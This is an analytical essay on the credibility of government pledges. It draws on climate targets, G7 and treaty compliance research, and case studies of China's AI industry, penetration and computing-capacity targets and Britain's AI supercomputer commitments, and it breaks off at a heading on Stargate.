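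Cooperation by a rising country is poor evidence of its intentions. While it is still weak, it has good reason to cooperate whether its aims are friendly or hostile, because hostility would provoke stronger countries into holding it back. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with American-led institutions. Americans could learn little from this about its long-term aims, since a China that planned to overturn those institutions later would have done the same. A country's resolve is easier to judge, because a country willing to fight while weak will be at least as willing when strong.

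Reassuring other countries can also leave honest governments worse off. A leader who intends to carry out a threat loses nothing by making it in public, and any weapons the country buys will be useful in a war. But a peaceful country that gives up weapons becomes more vulnerable, so honest governments hesitate to send strong signals of restraint. They can send weak signals instead, but dishonest governments can copy those. In AI, a country that sincerely stopped training a dangerous kind of model would still lose ground to competitors.

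The third reason is that outsiders often can't tell why a government acts as it does. China may want to control the South China Sea for its natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and only some of these motives would threaten the United States. A government with hostile aims will claim a harmless motive. Similarly, a country that refuses to let inspectors into its AI laboratories could be hiding a weapons project or protecting trade secrets.

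Voters might make promises of restraint more credible by punishing leaders who break them, but researchers disagree about whether they would. Yoder cites experiments in which people punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or didn't punish them at all for breaking assurances. Patell and Guest cite Takei, who concluded from a 2025 survey experiment that the fear of punishment can make assurances credible. Whether voters punish a broken promise probably depends largely on how they feel about the other country.

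Patell and Guest examine the hardest case, in which AI is about to make one country so powerful that it could threaten the survival of its rivals. Sunk costs fail here because an aggressive government has more to gain from seeming peaceful than a restrained one does. Write s for the cost of the signal, R for what a restrained government gains if its rivals believe it, and A for what an aggressive government gains. The signal separates the two only if

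A < s < R.

An aggressive government that can keep its rivals calm until it dominates them gains far more than a restrained one, so A is larger than R and no value of s distinguishes the two. If R is 5 and A is 20, the aggressive government would accept any s that the restrained one would accept. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word can still work if it is larger than what the government gains by doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be enough when the prize is world dominance. They suggest escrow, in which a country hands over assets that it gets back only if it keeps its promise. Even this may not be enough, because a sum that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer.

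Few AI safety pledges involve stakes this high. Breaking a promise to publish test results doesn't let a government dominate its rivals, so a moderate penalty could be enough to make the promise believable. Rivals may also doubt that AI could give a country such an advantage, in which case they need less reassurance. Yoder considers reassurance hard but possible, and suggests that the worried country can make it easier by taking some precautions whatever its rival says, because the rival then gains less by pretending.

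### Climate pledges

In 2020 David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for United Nations climate conferences. The experts rated how ambitious countries' Paris Agreement pledges were and how likely the countries were to keep them. According to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*, which summarises the study, the experts rated Europe highest on both. China came next for credibility, and the United States and Brazil came last. Countries with stable governments tended to have pledges that were both ambitious and credible.

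This seems to conflict with the idea that governments keep their promises by promising little. But the same experts rated both ambition and credibility, so their general opinion of a country may have influenced both answers. Stable governments may also be able to both promise and deliver more. In either case, the ratings wouldn't show that making a pledge bolder makes it more credible.

Events since 2020 allow a rough check on two of the ratings. Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News (*Is the Paris Agreement Working?*) that the low American score was partly due to the Trump administration's policies and might have been higher under President Biden. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered a second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The experts' pessimism looks justified, though it helped that Trump was also president when they gave their ratings.

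China's rating is harder to judge. At the time, China had pledged to cut its carbon intensity by 60 to 65% between 2005 and 2030. The London School of Economics estimated that it needed a further cut of 23% in 2026–2030 to reach 65%. This implies that reaching 60% would take only about 12%, roughly what China managed in the previous five years. The experts could therefore be right about the bottom of the range and wrong about the top. The researchers also attributed China's good prospects partly to its economic slowdown, which has nothing to do with whether the pledge was sincere.

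Net-zero targets, promises to emit no more greenhouse gas than the country removes, are mostly due around 2050, so nobody can yet check them against results. In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues graded them on whether the target was legally binding and had a credible plan, and whether current policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade. The European Union met all three criteria and received "higher confidence". About 90% of the targets received "lower" or "much lower" confidence.

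They then used the grades to estimate warming by 2100. Under current policies alone, it would be about 2.6°C. If governments also met the higher-confidence targets, it would be 2.4°C, and if they met all the net-zero targets, it would be 1.9°C. Most of the improvement therefore depends on the lower-confidence targets.

Rogelj and colleagues chose their three tests by judgement, and they acknowledge that neither a law nor a plan guarantees success. The current-emissions test has a stronger basis than the others, because a country whose emissions are already falling has shown that it can cut them.

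Zhang, Pye and colleagues (2026), in *Global implications of uncertainty in China's climate policy delivery*, adapted the method to Chinese targets. They replaced legal force with the rank of the body that issued the target, because Chinese climate policy depends more on executive authority than on legislation. They also checked whether the target was in the five-year plan and whether progress was on schedule. To measure progress, they divided the share of the distance covered by the share of the time used:

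progress index = [(current − start) ÷ (target − start)] ÷ (share of time elapsed).

Suppose a government plans to raise something from 100 to 200 in ten years and has reached 140 after five. It has made 40% of the planned increase in 50% of the time, so the index is 80% and progress is behind schedule.

Zhang and colleagues based half of each target's score on progress, 30% on the issuing body and 20% on inclusion in the plan. When they tried five other weightings, only two of the 47 targets changed category. But that doesn't show that the categories predict success. The researchers labelled the top third of unfinished targets "high" credibility, so a third would have received that label even if none were going to be met. Much of the progress data came from the government. The researchers also assumed steady progress, which would have made electric cars look like a failure in the years before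 their sales took off.

Long deadlines themselves make pledges less credible. In *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, Sprinz and Tørstad (2026) reviewed 72 articles and found that researchers repeatedly discuss time inconsistency, in which a government's best plan for the future stops being its best option once the future arrives. For example, politicians who promise to raise fuel taxes in 2040 won't have to face the angry drivers. A common proposal is to give the decision to a body that doesn't have to win elections, as many countries have done by letting central banks set interest rates. Governments have rarely done this for climate policy.

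### Summit promises

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies whose summits also include the European Union. Every year since 1996, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has used public documents and news reports to score how well G7 members comply with their commitments. A member gets +1 for fully complying with a commitment, 0 for partly complying, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against it. The group converts the average to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2, so a country that partly complied with everything would score 50%.

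van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave members an average of 80% on 20 commitments, out of 148 that leaders made at the summit in Canada. This doesn't mean that governments kept 80% of the promises. The scores for eight members on 20 commitments add up to 106 cases of full compliance, 45 of partial compliance and 9 failures, so members fully kept their promises 66% of the time.

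AI commitments score higher than average. The two in the 2025 set, on helping small businesses adopt AI and on using it in energy systems, both scored 88%. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, found an average of 92% for earlier AI commitments, compared with 78% for all subjects since the G7 began, and concluded that governments keep their leaders' promises. But the 92% average covers only four of the 32 AI commitments that leaders made between 2018 and 2023. *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 summit, gives an average of 74% for digital commitments in general, based on 22 assessments.

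The AI promises were also easy to keep. In 2019 leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and scored 100%. In 2021 they promised to "rally all partners" around their approach to AI, and scored 94%. G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gives 94% for a promise to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities" at work, which would be hard to fail outright. The lowest of the four scores, 75%, was for a 2018 promise to promote worker retraining programmes, which required governments to do something more definite.

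The larger G20, which includes China, shows the same pattern. In 2023 its leaders promised to promote international cooperation and further discussions on AI governance. G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) gives members an average compliance score of 95%, with full scores for both the United States and China. The two countries could have kept a promise to discuss AI governance even while accusing each other of reckless AI development.

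Commitments on other subjects also suggest that vague promises score better. In the 2025 set, a promise to take "actions that support biological diversity" scored 100%. The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to produce a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, including minimum criteria that the market would have to meet, and no member fully complied with it. Twenty commitments are too few to prove the pattern, and the researchers chose which ones to assess, but it is reason enough to read the wording of a promise before using its score.

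The scores are more useful for comparing members. France, Japan and the United States had the three lowest scores from the G7 Research Group for the 2024 summit, and again for 2025. The European Union, Britain and Canada were near the top both times. A country's record is therefore some guide to how it will do the next year, at least on promises of this kind and by the same scorers' standards.

### Treaties

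Governments obey most of their treaties most of the time. In the early 1990s the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that breaches usually come from unclear rules or a lack of money and expertise, so governments need help more than punishment. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance may be high because treaties require so little.

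Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. A country that agrees to cut a tariff from 20% to 19% has little reason to cheat. If it agrees to cut it to 2%, its manufacturers will press it to break the deal, and other countries will need some way to punish it. Deep agreements should therefore need stronger enforcement, and high compliance without any enforcement suggests that an agreement is shallow. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fits this argument because it asked a lot and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

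The main difficulty with this argument is that nobody can observe what governments would have done without the treaty. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examined this problem using an International Monetary Fund rule under which countries promise not to restrict payments for trade and other everyday international transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein argued that countries tended to accept it when they were already ready to follow it. When she used a statistical model to allow for differences between countries that researchers can't observe directly, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year with a different method. They compared countries that accepted the rule with similar ones that didn't, and found that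 the commitment did have an effect.

The dispute matters more to someone designing a treaty than to someone forecasting whether a country will comply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of countries that sign a treaty follow its rule, compared with 50% of those that don't. An outsider who knows nothing else about a country should then raise the estimate from 50% to 90% on learning that it has signed, even if 88% of the signatories would have followed the rule anyway and signing raised their compliance by only two percentage points. But a signature is this informative only when countries that don't intend to comply stay out. If a treaty is so shallow or so badly policed that everyone signs, the signature provides no information.

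### Ranking the predictors

Seven features of a pledge come up repeatedly as signs that a government will keep it. The table ranks them by strength of evidence.

| Predictor | Strength of evidence | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Progress before the pledge | Strong | Outcomes in industrial plans and treaties |
| Domestic beneficiaries | Fairly strong | Outcomes, mostly in individual cases |
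| Law | Moderate | Mixed outcomes, plus expert judgement |
| Budget | Moderate | Mixed outcomes in individual cases |
| Interim dates | Weak | A few outcomes, plus expert judgement |
| Independent reporting | Weak for follow-through | Outcomes, but about honest reporting |
| Staff | Weak | Mostly expert opinion |

Laws, budgets and interim dates tend to occur together, so counting them as separate evidence can make a pledge look more credible than it is. Suppose kept pledges are twice as likely as broken ones to have a law behind them, and that the same is true of budgets and interim dates. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that a pledge will be kept and treats the three signals as independent will reach 89%. But if the government passed the law, approved the budget and set the dates because progress was already good, the signals amount to one piece of evidence, and the estimate should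 be 67%.

**Progress before the pledge** predicted several of the results in Made in China 2025, where rail and wind power had largely succeeded before the plan began. It also predicted failure in Europe, whose share of chip production had been falling for years when the Commission promised to double it. The treaty research supports this signal too, if von Stein is right that countries sign when they are ready to comply. Prior progress is the best starting point for a forecaster, although trends do break, as electric cars showed, and a pledge that only continues a trend may not change anything.

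**Domestic beneficiaries** are people or firms at home who gain if the government keeps its promise and can make trouble if it doesn't. India fell far short of its rooftop solar target, which relied on electricity companies that stood to lose from it. Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that human rights treaties did the most good in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Citizens there had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of getting them. Australia's carbon price took effect in 2012, but the people who lost from it were better organised than those who gained, and a new government repealed it in 2014.

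Making a pledge **legally binding** helps, but how much depends on what happens to a government that breaks the law. The European Union set each member country a binding renewable energy target for 2020, and only France missed its target, although some countries met theirs by buying other countries' surplus on paper. The EU's energy-saving target for 2020 was not binding, and the EU was off track in 2019 but met it with help from the pandemic. But governments may accept binding targets mainly where they expect to succeed. Halfway through China's 13th Five-Year Plan, binding targets were behind schedule about as often as non-binding ones.

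Britain put its promise to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid into law in 2015, two years after first reaching that level. It cut aid to 0.5% in 2021. The law only required ministers to explain to Parliament why they had missed the target, so they faced very little penalty for breaking it.

**Budgets** show what a government is trying to do, not what it will achieve. China spent heavily on its chip industry but still made well under half of the chips it used in 2025. Money already spent is better evidence than money announced, but a government can still abandon a project it has spent money on. In 2023 Britain cancelled the northern section of its HS2 high-speed railway after spending billions of pounds on the project. It also matters who controls the money. Most of the funding for Europe's chip plan was supposed to come from governments and companies that the European Commission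 didn't control.

**Interim dates** let an outsider correct a forecast early. For 18 of the 20 commitments from the 2025 G7 summit, the average score changed by at most 13 percentage points between the interim report in December and the final one in June. The interim scores were therefore a good guide to the final ones, though the same group assessed both. There is much less evidence that setting an interim date makes a government more likely to succeed. Rogelj and colleagues recommend near-term targets, but this is their judgement.

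**Independent reporting** mainly helps outsiders find out what happened. Reported pollution jumped after China installed automatic air monitors, which is strong evidence that outside measurement makes reports more accurate, but it doesn't show that officials went on to clean the air. In theory, accepting an outside checker also makes a pledge more credible, because a government that plans to report its failures as successes has more to lose from one. It would be useful to know whether governments that accept checkers keep more of their promises, but a fair comparison is difficult because honest governments may be more willing to accept them.

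**Staffing** has the least evidence behind it. The experts in Victor's survey thought China and other non-democracies would comply partly because their administrations were good at carrying out complicated policies, and Chayes and Chayes blamed many treaty breaches on a lack of trained people. These are opinions about why governments succeed or fail, and they don't show that hiring more people would have changed the result. A lack of staff is more informative than a large staff, because an AI testing institute with no engineers won't test the models it promised to test, while one with 200 employees may or may not.

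## How should today's AI capability pledges be read?

The signs that a government will keep a promise are useful only to outsiders who know what it promised. This can be hard to establish for AI capability pledges, because a government may announce a percentage without defining it, or a sum of money that belongs to someone else. Asking five questions reveals most of these problems. What is the government counting? What was the count at the start? Who reports the result? What can outsiders see for themselves? Who loses if the pledge fails?

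| Pledge | What counts | Starting figure | Who reports | What outsiders can see | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's core AI industry: 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | Sales of "core" AI firms, loosely defined | No official one | Industry ministry | Accounts of listed firms | Hardly anyone |
| China's AI Plus: over 70% by 2027 | Undefined | None given with the target | Several state bodies, with different measures | Surveys, device sales | Hardly anyone |
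| China's AI computing capacity | Calculations per second, often with no precision stated | Yes | Industry ministry | Buildings and power, but rarely use | Local governments with idle data centres |
| Britain's public AI computing: 20 times more by 2030 | Calculations per second, at low precision | Yes | Government | The machines and who uses them | Researchers and universities |
| Stargate: $500 billion by early 2029 | "Investment", loosely defined | One site already under construction | The companies | Sites, power, some accounts | Investors and lenders |

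### An industry that passed its 2030 target in 2025

China's New Generation AI Development Plan, issued by the State Council in July 2017, called for the "core" AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, with "related" industries roughly ten times as big. According to the industry ministry, the core industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. China therefore seems to have met its 2030 target five years early, but the figures are comparable only if the ministry defined the core industry as the plan did.

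*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), an early Oxford study of the plan, found the boundary of the core industry "fuzzy". The best guide was a 2016 document in which the planning agency listed core technologies such as deep learning research, chips, sensors and computer vision, and put smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots in separate categories. That list would put general-purpose image recognition software in the core industry but not a self-driving car built with it, and plenty of firms make both. Forecasters at the time also agreed little on what to count. Ding cites a McKinsey report in which estimates of the world AI market in 2025 ran from $644 million to $126 billion.

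Ding reads the targets as gross output, which counts all sales, including those between companies. Suppose a firm sells AI chips to a server maker for 10 million yuan, the server maker sells servers to a cloud company for 15 million, and the cloud company sells AI services for 25 million. Gross output is 50 million, although final customers paid only 25 million. An industry's gross output can therefore grow when companies split up and start selling to each other.

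The plan's drafters also gave no official starting figure, so Ding took one from the market research firm iiMedia. The table lists it with later figures. The 2020 figure was converted from dollars.

| Year | Reported size (billion yuan) | Label | Source of the figure | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 | AI industry | iiMedia | |
| 2019 | 51 | Core AI industry | Industry ministry | |
| 2020 | About 300 | AI industry | Ministry's research institute | Over 150 (core) |
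| Mid-2022 | Over 400 | Core AI industry | Industry ministry | |
| 2025 | Over 1,200 | Core AI industry | Industry ministry | Over 400 (core) |

The 2019 figure comes from a vice-minister quoted in Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). On that measure, the industry had to almost triple in one year to reach the target of 150 billion yuan by 2020. The 2020 figure, from Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds $40b in 2020* (2021), is twice the target, but the institute also reported growth of only 15% that year. That growth rate implies that, on the institute's wider measure, the industry was worth about 260 billion yuan in 2019, which is five times the vice-minister's figure and already above the 2020 target.

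The jump between 2019 and 2022 is the strangest part of the record. In June 2022 the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, said that the core AI industry had passed 400 billion yuan and that China had more than 3,000 AI companies, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). That is nearly eight times the 2019 value, but the number of companies had risen only about 15%, from 2,600. Average sales per company would have had to grow from about 20 million yuan to over 130 million. The generative AI boom can't explain this, because ChatGPT didn't appear until November 2022.

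A 2023 forecast from another institute under the same ministry adds to the doubt. It estimated that the core would grow by 24.8% a year and pass 600 billion yuan in 2026, Global Times reported. Working backwards at that rate gives about 250 billion for 2022, well below the 400 billion the minister had already announced. Probably either the ministry widened its definition between 2019 and 2022 or its institutes never shared one. A few very large companies moving into AI could also have raised the total without adding many firms, but they would have had to sell an enormous amount very quickly.

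The growth since 2022 is easier to believe, because Chinese companies have released many popular models and spent heavily on chips, but the figures are still loose. In December 2025, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reported a forecast by the ministry's institute of over 1.2 trillion yuan for the year. Eleven days later, Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reported the ministry's own figure as "exceeding 1 trillion". In March 2026, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reported that the minister had given the higher figure. Both figures can be true, but an outsider can't tell whether the ministry had new data or had adopted its institute's forecast.

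Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) still gave a total of more than 1.2 trillion yuan in December 2026, though the number of companies had risen from 6,200 to 6,600. The state newspaper Economic Daily reported that the industry grew by about 40% in 2025. At that rate the total for 2026 would be close to 1.7 trillion, so the 1.2 trillion is presumably the 2025 figure. Economic Daily also described an industry running from AI chips to "industry applications", but the planning agency's 2016 list had mostly left such applications out of the core.

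China's AI industry has grown a great deal since 2017 under any plausible definition. The reported totals are much weaker evidence that China met its 2025 target of 400 billion yuan for the core industry, as that target was understood in 2017. The ministry that promotes the industry also measures it, and nobody would have lost much if the total had been 300 billion. Another reason for caution is that in December 2021 Shanghai set the same 400 billion yuan goal for its own AI industry by 2025. Shanghai may have been very ambitious, but more probably it was counting something much broader.

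### What 70% penetration might mean

The State Council's AI Plus document of August 2025 sets targets of 70% for 2027 and over 90% by 2030 for the use of "smart terminals, intelligent agents and other such applications". The Chinese text doesn't state a denominator, and "other such applications" leaves open what counts. The official English summary in China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) omits "other such". The Chinese text uses the same term for both years, although another English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, wrongly suggesting a change of measure.

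Chinese officials can define a target precisely when they choose to. The annex to the government's 5G plan sets a target of 85% for personal 5G use, defined as the number of 5G phone subscribers divided by the national population, so anyone with those two numbers can check whether China met it. A second target, 45% of large and medium-sized industrial firms, refers to the official classification of company sizes. AI Plus has no comparable definition, so no one can check whether China has met its target. Officials have already published at least six figures that might be used to measure it.

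| What "penetration" might mean | Latest figure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger manufacturers using large AI models to change how they work | 10.6% |
| Larger manufacturers using any AI | Over 30% |
| Important manufacturing tasks done with AI, at larger manufacturers | 34.2% |
| People using generative AI | Over 50% |
| Business tasks that involve AI in the most advanced smart factories | Over 70% |
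| AI in "key industries", with no explanation of the measure | Over 80% |

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports the last figure, which comes from the planning agency. If officials adopted that measure for AI Plus, China would have met the 2027 target by December 2026, but if they adopted the first, it would still be far short. The reported share of larger manufacturers using any AI has also hardly changed. The minister put it at more than 30% at the end of 2025, and in December 2026 a senior official in the same ministry again said that it had "exceeded 30 percent". Both statements give only a lower limit, so the share may still have grown.

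The share of people using generative AI is the most useful of the six, because it comes from a regular survey with a clear subject. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports over 700 million users by June 2026, about half of China's 1.4 billion people. The same survey organisation had found 36.5% a year earlier. At that pace, the share would reach roughly 70% at the end of 2027, so the target has about an even chance of being met on this measure.

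This measure is generous, though, because most of these people use AI for conversation, and 76% use it to answer questions, whereas an agent carries out tasks. The 90% target would also be nearly impossible to meet on this measure, since it would require about 1.26 billion users and China has only about 1.1 billion people online.

Adoption can also be estimated from device sales. Chinese companies shipped over 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026. If they all went to people in China who didn't already have one, it would take about five years at that rate for 70% of the population to own one. In practice, many buyers are replacing an AI phone with a newer one, and some devices go abroad. In 2026 the industry ministry and other departments began to apply national standards that grade AI devices by intelligence, with test methods for each grade.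 These standards could give the target a proper definition, but they could also make it easy to meet if the lowest grade counts.

An outsider should therefore forecast the announcement and the actual use separately. The government will very likely, perhaps with a probability of 90% or more, announce that it has passed 70% on some measure. It is much less likely that 70% of people or firms in China will be regularly using AI agents by the end of 2027. In the formula for judging reports of success, f is the chance that officials can report a miss as a success. An undefined target has a very high f, so the announcement itself will be almost no evidence that the target was met.

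Fujian repeated the 70% and 90% targets unchanged in November 2025, according to gmt8press' *Fujian* (2025), although provinces usually raise growth targets. One reason may be that 90% leaves little room to go higher. I suspect another is that provincial leaders get no credit for promising 75% instead of 70% when nobody can calculate the figure.

Provinces compete on targets they can measure. Zhejiang wants its larger makers of AI devices to have revenue of over 500 billion yuan by 2027, and Shandong set a target of about 400 billion for its AI device industry in 2026. A province could meet these sales targets without its residents using AI any more than before.

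Some national plans for single sectors are also easier to check. The "AI Plus Software" plan of October 2026 aims to put AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028 and to create 100 flagship agent applications, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). Outsiders could count both, although the 20,000 might include companies that buy a licence and never use it.

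### Whether a vague plan can still work

A week after the State Council published AI Plus, Scott Singer, who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argued in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025) that it would fall short. He compared it with Internet Plus, a mid-2010s campaign to bring internet services into traditional industries. Internet Plus could draw on a large venture capital industry that was creating an average of 238 new funds a year, but in the second quarter of 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade.

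Singer's second argument is that AI is harder to adopt than mobile payments and food delivery apps, which already worked when Chinese companies began to spread them. Those companies mainly needed money to find customers, but a hospital that wants to use AI has to spend months or years fitting it to its procedures, its other systems and the law. Investors who want quick returns won't pay for that work, and local governments are too deep in debt to pay for it instead.

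The funding argument has weakened since. Chinese AI chip designers such as Moore Threads and Biren and model developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax have raised money on the stock market. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that some large banks were aiming in March 2026 to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. But most of that money has gone to companies that make chips and models, and it doesn't pay for the years a hospital needs to adjust. The gap between the 30% of larger manufacturers that use some AI and the 10.6% that use large models in their business fits Singer's second argument well.

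Other analysts think it is a mistake to judge the plan by its numbers. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for MERICS, calls the targets aspirational and notes that some observers see them as signals to officials and firms about where to put their effort. As Singer describes how this is meant to work, Beijing announces a priority, local governments and private investors fund it, many projects fail, and enough succeed to make the campaign worthwhile.

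There is some evidence that companies respond this way. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management points out in the DigiChina forum that Zhipu adapted its models to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips before the government had finished its new five-year plan, because public-sector customers in effect require Chinese hardware. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper than they are when public buyers compare bids. A foreign server priced at 90 million yuan would lose to a Chinese one priced at 100 million, which would count as 80 million. Subsidies have also reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips.

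These incentives change what companies do even if no one calculates a penetration rate. But the mobilisation argument is hard to test, because its defenders can make almost any result fit it. If China misses its 70% target, they can say the number was only a signal. A proper test would require an outsider to find companies that changed their plans because of the campaign, as Zhipu seems to have done, and compare them with similar companies that had no reason to change theirs.

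The record of Internet Plus doesn't settle the question either. Singer cites economic growth of more than 6% a year from 2015 until the pandemic as a sign of its effects, but growth had been faster before 2015 and was slowing throughout. His better evidence is that China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Arcesati suggests watching output per worker in each industry, which would show whether companies gain anything from the AI they install. That is a sensible test, but it will take years and depends on official output figures.

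### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the period to 2030, in March 2026. AI appears in it 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, in the DigiChina forum. Yet *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen, 2026), a commentary in the business magazine Caixin, describes the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions are fair, because the plan contains a great deal about using AI in existing industries and much less about making the most advanced models.

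Some of the plan's commitments are much firmer than others. The government says it will build computing clusters at national hubs, buy computing services from private suppliers, collect national datasets for training AI, and lower the cost of computing for smaller firms. Outsiders can check whether most of these things happen, but the specialists' accounts give no amounts for them. Other commitments are only to "explore" such things as very large computing clusters and paths towards general-purpose AI, which a government can do by holding a conference.

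Triolo notes that the section on chips has no headline target for performance or capacity. The drafters may have learned from Made in China 2025, whose numerical targets alarmed foreign governments and made its failures easy to identify, including the miss on chip self-sufficiency. They may also be unsure how fast Chinese chipmakers can advance under export controls. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, finds the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics" on giving companies access to data from state-funded research. The drafters didn't explain who would choose the companies or how much data they would get.

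A plan without numerical targets may still be followed by large changes. Jeremy Wallace, the political scientist who compared provincial growth with electricity use, observes in the same forum that Chinese clean-energy plans have tended to promise too little. China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025, far more than anyone had planned. To judge a goal with no number, an outsider can look at how much computing the government buys and how much banks lend, and largely ignore how often the plan mentions AI.

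### Computing capacity and idle data centres

Computing power seems the easiest part of AI to count, and is usually measured in EFLOPS, or billion billion calculations per second. In October 2023, China's industry ministry and five other departments set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of total capacity by 2025, with 35% of it for AI, or about 105 EFLOPS. At the end of 2024, officials put AI capacity at 90 EFLOPS, close to the target with a year to go. In January 2026, a vice-minister said AI capacity had reached 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026).

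China can't have multiplied its AI computing power by almost 18 in a year. The most likely explanation is a change of unit. A chip can do more calculations per second if each one is less precise, and AI needs less precision than most scientific work. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 67 trillion calculations per second with 32-bit numbers and about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers, almost 15 times as many. Earlier Chinese totals generally used 32 bits, and more recent AI totals have used 16. If all of the 90 EFLOPS had come from H100s, the switch alone would have raised the total to about 1,330. Many chips in China gain less from the switch, so part of the rise must be real. Outsiders would need two totals at the same precision to know how much.

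Capacity figures also don't measure use. Local governments rushed to build data centres to meet regional digital targets, often with little regard for demand or power supply, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China in the DigiChina forum. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that, by Chinese media estimates, up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. That is the upper end of an unofficial estimate, but targets for computing power could lead to this result because city officials can meet them by installing chips, whether or not anyone uses them.

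Usage rates can greatly change the totals. A country with 1,000 EFLOPS of capacity in use 20% of the time averages 200 EFLOPS of work, while a country with 500 EFLOPS in use 60% of the time averages 300. Data centres in remote western provinces may also be too far from users to answer their requests quickly, and small centres with older chips are poorly suited to training large models.

Schaefer also reports a "cloud utilization rate" of about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. This seems to describe how organisations get their computing power rather than how much of it is in use, since she attributes the gap to state companies and government agencies that run their own equipment instead of renting from a cloud provider. The figure still helps to explain the waste, because many small data centres are competing for scarce AI chips that a big provider would keep busier.

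The new five-year plan is partly an attempt to correct this. It provides for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, a national network to send work to underused centres, and more use of public cloud services. Schaefer thinks Beijing is focusing on efficiency because it can do little more to speed up advanced chip production. If she is right, capacity could grow more slowly over the next few years even as the plan makes progress, and an outsider who looked only at the total would mistake this for failure.

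### Britain's supercomputers

Britain has promised to expand its public computing power for AI, and its record is a good test of how a change of government affects a pledge. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion high-precision calculations per second. It also promised more money for the AI Research Resource, a group of machines that researchers can use for free.

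Labour won the election in July 2024 and shelved both the following month, withdrawing £800 million from the Edinburgh machine and £500 million from the research resource. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building to house the computer. Anyone who had checked in 2023 whether the Treasury had allocated the funds would have had good reason to doubt the pledge, even though the government was sincere and a respected university was already building.

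The government then changed course. In January 2025 it accepted a recommendation to expand the research resource at least 20-fold by 2030, and in June it set aside up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. It is less clear whether the revived machine will be exascale. If it isn't, Britain will get a less powerful supercomputer than the one promised in 2023, several years late.

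The 20-fold target is better defined than most. The starting point is 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025, so the target is 420. Nearly all of the 21 comes from Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips at a cost of £225 million. As in China, the unit makes the machine look more powerful because it counts very low-precision calculations. On the high-precision test used to rank the world's supercomputers, Isambard-AI reaches about 0.2 exaFLOPS. Comparing Britain's 21 with China's 1,590 would be meaningless without converting them to the same precision.

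The unit is fine if the government keeps using it, but newer chips may make the target easier to reach than it looks. If the chips of 2030 do five times as many low-precision calculations as those in Bristol, Britain will need only about four times as many chips to reach 420. Outsiders can check the result because the machines are public, their specifications are published, and researchers who can't get time on them will complain.

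### Stargate

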